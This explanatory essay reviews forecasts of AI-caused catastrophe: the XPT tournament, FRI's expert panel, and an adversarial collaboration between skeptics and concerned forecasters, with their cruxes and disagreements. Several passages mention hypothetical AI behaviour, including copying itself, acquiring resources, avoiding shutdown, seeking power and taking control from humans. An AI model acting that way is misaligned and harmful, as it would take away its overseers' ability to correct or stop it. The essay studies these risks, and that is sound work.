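The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, though the outcomes surprised them too. On the Olympiad question, they gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence for the experts' view of AI progress because the outcomes weren't independent. Rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to a single observation that favors the experts' view by a factor of perhaps two to four.

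The experts were not more accurate than the superforecasters on other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The experts had expected $3.50, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Climate specialists made those forecasts, so the errors aren't direct evidence against the AI experts. But they suggest that specialists expect the technology they study to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

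Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, and the most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

Karger had expected this. In 2024 he told Rodriguez and Harris that participants with very different views of AI risk gave similar answers to most short-term questions. For instance, experts who disagreed about the cost of training large AI systems mostly agreed about the danger.

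More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematics problem on the scale of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven.

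These results support the premise that powerful AI will arrive this century, and probably sooner than most superforecasters thought. An Olympiad medal is not evidence of whether such an AI would have a reason to kill people, or whether people could stop it. Superforecasters who assumed in the closing survey that AGI would arrive by 2070 still put extinction by 2100 at 1%. A superforecaster could therefore accept the whole argument about timing and still give an estimate only a third of the experts' 3%.

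One of Todd's findings favours the people who expected slower change. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. If AI's abilities take a long time to spread through the economy, governments and companies may have more time to deal with dangerous systems than the benchmark scores suggest.

### A larger panel in 2026

FRI now regularly surveys a larger group of experts, a panel of 339 people from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe, defined almost exactly as in the XPT. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at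 both mental and physical tasks. The panel's overall medians appear in FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
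| Panel experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's 5% estimate for 2100 is a little over twice the XPT superforecasters' and a little under half the XPT experts'. Its estimate for 2030 is almost the same as the one the XPT experts gave in 2022, but it covers about four and a half years instead of eight, so the implied risk per year is about 50% higher.

The lower figures for 2050 and 2100 don't show that AI experts have become less worried, because LEAP's panel has different members from the XPT's. Of the 277 LEAP experts covered in *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at think tanks. The two sets of forecasts were also made four years apart, but much of the news in between was of faster progress than people had expected, and the panel believes faster progress raises the risk. Its broader membership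 is therefore a more likely reason for the lower numbers, which suggests that the XPT's small group of AI experts was more worried than a wider group would have been.

The panel's experts also put the risk by 2100 five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Their figures for rapid progress nearly match those of the XPT's AI experts, so someone who expects rapid progress could use the panel's forecasts and arrive close to the 2022 experts' 12%.

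FRI also asked four leading AI models the same question. In September 2026, their median estimates were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, closer to the XPT experts' estimates than to the new panel's. One model had matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark that July. But that record, like the superforecasters' own, comes from questions whose answers were known soon after the forecasts, and the models may have learned from the same published arguments and estimates as everyone else.

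The panel's superforecasters think AI could do serious harm. FRI asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, higher than the experts' 62% and twice the public's 35%.

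## Why did months of argument move neither group?

Forecasts for AI risk shifted a little during the tournament. McCluskey (2023), who took part as a superforecaster, reports in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the superforecasters moved away from the experts by becoming more skeptical during the discussion stages, but that the gap on AI still narrowed somewhat. The experts must therefore have lowered their estimates by more than the superforecasters did. Specialists in existential risk generally showed no clear trend.

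After months of hearing the case for high estimates, the superforecasters gave lower ones. McCluskey thought this was clear evidence for skepticism about AI risk, but he didn't know how much weight to give it. Neither group seemed to know much about the subject that he didn't, and he suspected that many of the changes were "the blind leading the blind".

Some people did change their minds. An expert who commented on McCluskey's post remembered persuading "quite a few people" to raise their estimates by mentioning things they hadn't considered and clearing up misreadings of the questions, but conceded that the overall change was small. A median stays the same if about as many people move up past it as move down. However, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants, so offsetting changes probably explain only a small part of why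 the medians barely moved.

### A question on which the experts gave way

The groups' forecasts moved much closer together on the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment. McCluskey reports that the experts' forecast fell from $10 billion to $180 million, while the superforecasters' rose a little. Forecasters with low estimates had argued that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that large companies were cutting their budgets. They also expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to offset growth in model size.

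Later evidence supports the higher forecasts. By July 2023, less than a year after the tournament closed, McCluskey had seen an estimate that a model planned by the AI company Anthropic would cost up to $150 million. The participants least concerned about AI had forecast $100 million for 2030, and the most concerned had forecast only $156 million. The other side had persuaded the experts to abandon a higher number, which was in the right direction, so agreement in the XPT did not guarantee accuracy.

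This change may have involved very few people. A similar question, about the most computing power used in an AI experiment, was optional for most participants, and 33 superforecasters, two AI experts and five other experts answered it. If a similar group answered the cost question, one or two people changing their minds could explain most of the drop.

### Why the lack of agreement is puzzling

FRI's 2023 report called the groups' failure to converge its most puzzling scientific question, because participants had money at stake and had exchanged millions of words. In the 2025 journal version, Karger and colleagues contrast two models of how participants might have thought.

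In one model, the participants are Bayesian agents, who start with a probability and adjust it based on how well each new piece of evidence fits each possibility. Karger and colleagues think the XPT's results would be puzzling if participants had behaved this way. In the other model, participants are "boundedly rational" people who look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. They can do this more freely on questions about 2100, because nobody will be able to show them they were wrong.

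Karger and colleagues favour the second model, citing two pieces of evidence. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, as one would expect if the prospect of being scored kept them careful. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, even though FRI was paying them to predict those forecasts correctly.

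Neither finding rules out careful reasoning. Someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2050s should also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Both findings concern the most worried people, so they don't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their minds.

Bayesian agents can also fail to converge, even when they see the same evidence and interpret it the same way. Suppose both groups read an argument that doubles the odds of extinction. The experts would go from 3% to about 5.8%, and the superforecasters from 0.38% to about 0.76%. Both would have updated correctly, and the experts' estimate would still be nearly eight times the superforecasters'. To close the gap, they would have to treat each other's opinions as evidence, which depends on how much each group trusts the other's judgment. In 2022 neither group had a track record on the tournament's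 questions.

### What the participants blamed

Participants gave more practical reasons. McCluskey thought the tournament spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. FRI asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He found that the discussion became much less productive after a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. When he read other teams' summaries near the end, he rarely found anything important that his own team had missed.

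McCluskey did have one success, with a superforecaster who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causation, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that the superforecaster had other doubts that never came up. If most skeptics had several separate doubts, a debate covering dozens of subjects would rarely reach all of them.

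The written format made this harder. Laird, another participant, had often changed his mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread where people replied at different times. He wanted to hold calls to examine the assumptions behind the forecasts. A third participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. That person spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, thought most other people's notes were hastily written, and felt little connection to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

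A reader of the announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The dropouts left fewer people to argue the experts' side. Superforecasters made up about 55% of those who answered the question on AI extinction, and a larger share on some optional questions. McCluskey thought this imbalance created mild peer pressure against the experts' side. He also guessed that superforecasters were more persuasive because they had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities.

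The experts' backgrounds may also have mattered. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. If the experts he met were typical, superforecasters had less reason to defer to them.

These complaints are plausible, but dropout and low effort can't explain why the most active participants didn't change their estimates either. Telling the other explanations apart required another experiment, with fewer questions and better conversations.

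### A second attempt

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that FRI ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. A version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The 22 participants spent eight weeks on AI alone, with moderators, video calls and seminars with AI experts. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and written good rationales. The concerned group had 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended them as people who could explain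 the case for concern clearly.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This included extinction, but also a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues report these forecasts:

| AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptical, start | Skeptical, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
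|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the skeptics' mean moved away from the concerned group's. Five skeptics raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered them. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs.

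Arguments from the skeptics seem to have caused little of that drop. Three of the six said that after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, governments and the public took AI more seriously than they had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth now thought AI was more likely to take control without causing an existential catastrophe as the study defined it. The sixth gave no explanation. Concerned participants were therefore willing to change their forecasts substantially in response to news, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they were only looking for confirmation.

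### Had they simply not understood each other?

After the XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing many other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this kind of explanation. In their project, the median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

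The study replaced the XPT's scattered written exchanges with focused conversation, and the gap remained, which is good evidence that the XPT's format was not to blame. It is weaker evidence about whether argument can change minds in general, because FRI picked skeptics who still gave low estimates after months of debate and were therefore unusually hard to persuade. The concerned group also spent less than half as much time on the project as the skeptics did. One XPT participant had said that team loyalty made people stubborn, and dividing people into "skeptical" and "concerned" camps is unlikely to have reduced that loyalty.

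The two groups were also further apart than those in the XPT. The median AI expert in the XPT gave a 3% chance of extinction, which is below the lowest starting forecast in the concerned group and equal to the highest in the skeptical group. Someone at 3% might be easier to persuade than someone at 25%.

### Would events by 2030 change their minds?

Another possibility was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked cruxes by the size of the change in a forecast, weighted by how likely that change was, so a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen would rank low.

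Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If the event happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average is still 25%, because anyone who expected their estimate to fall on average should lower it now. A crux is useful because its two possible answers lead to very different estimates. They calculate that knowing the answer to a question like this is worth 5–10% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the people in each group had a question that was this informative.

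One of the best questions for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair, with one person from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

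The skeptics' forecasts show why the effect is so small. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the skeptics gave this finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Those numbers imply that the estimate would fall only to about 0.09% if the finding never came. The skeptics therefore expected to learn almost nothing, even though they agreed that such a finding would be alarming. The concerned group would become less worried if AI progressed for years without such a finding.

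Most of the other leading cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They would also have changed their estimates a lot after a war between major powers. Karger thought this might be because such a war could set off a race to build more powerful AI. Skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities, which are common topics in the public debate, were weak cruxes for both groups.

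The 5% figure covers one question at a time, so it doesn't limit how much all the evidence available by 2030 could change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) notes that the cruxes are probably related. For instance, if METR finds that AI systems seek power, AI is also more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI systems without help. FRI didn't ask how participants would react to several such events together.

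### More agreement about the next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least one of a range of bad outcomes would happen in the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population because of AI with the wrong goals, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median estimate was 40% in the concerned group and 30% in the skeptical group.

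Part of this agreement comes from asking about more outcomes over a much longer period. If the risk were the same every year, a 30% chance over a thousand years would mean a chance of just under 3% by 2100, more than 20 times the skeptics' estimate for existential catastrophe. Some of the difference arises because the thousand-year question counted less severe outcomes, but the skeptics also expected the danger to come later. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force determining what happens in the world was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics.

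Those dates are hard to interpret because someone could give an early date without expecting a disaster. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the question covered a future in which people willingly follow the advice of trustworthy AI, or gradually turn themselves into artificial intelligences. Still, the answers help explain how the skeptics could expect so little risk from AI while expecting it to become very capable this century. Some of them thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

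As in the XPT, the difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group said 32% and the skeptics 1%. The concerned group's estimate was 32 times as high, compared with 167 times for existential catastrophe at the end of the study, but the gap was wider in percentage points, at 31 instead of about 20. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

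### Who has to prove their case?

Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

These starting points put the burden of proof on opposite sides. People who think change is normally slow want strong evidence, not just a plausible story, from anyone predicting extinction within decades. People who think less intelligent species tend to lose out want strong evidence from anyone who expects humanity to be safe alongside a more intelligent AI. Each side could therefore understand the other's argument and still find the evidence too weak.

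The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were very useful for forecasting and wanted real demonstrations. The skeptics' caution is reasonable, because an argument that depends on several uncertain steps can easily be wrong. But if AI became dangerous suddenly, a demonstration might come too late to be useful.

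Personality could play a part. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The institute didn't measure either trait, and the concerned participants may just have had less free time.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect a trusted colleague to change position only after learning something important. Treating colleagues' opinions as evidence in this way is reasonable, but it can also stop a whole group from changing its mind, as each member waits for the others to do so first.
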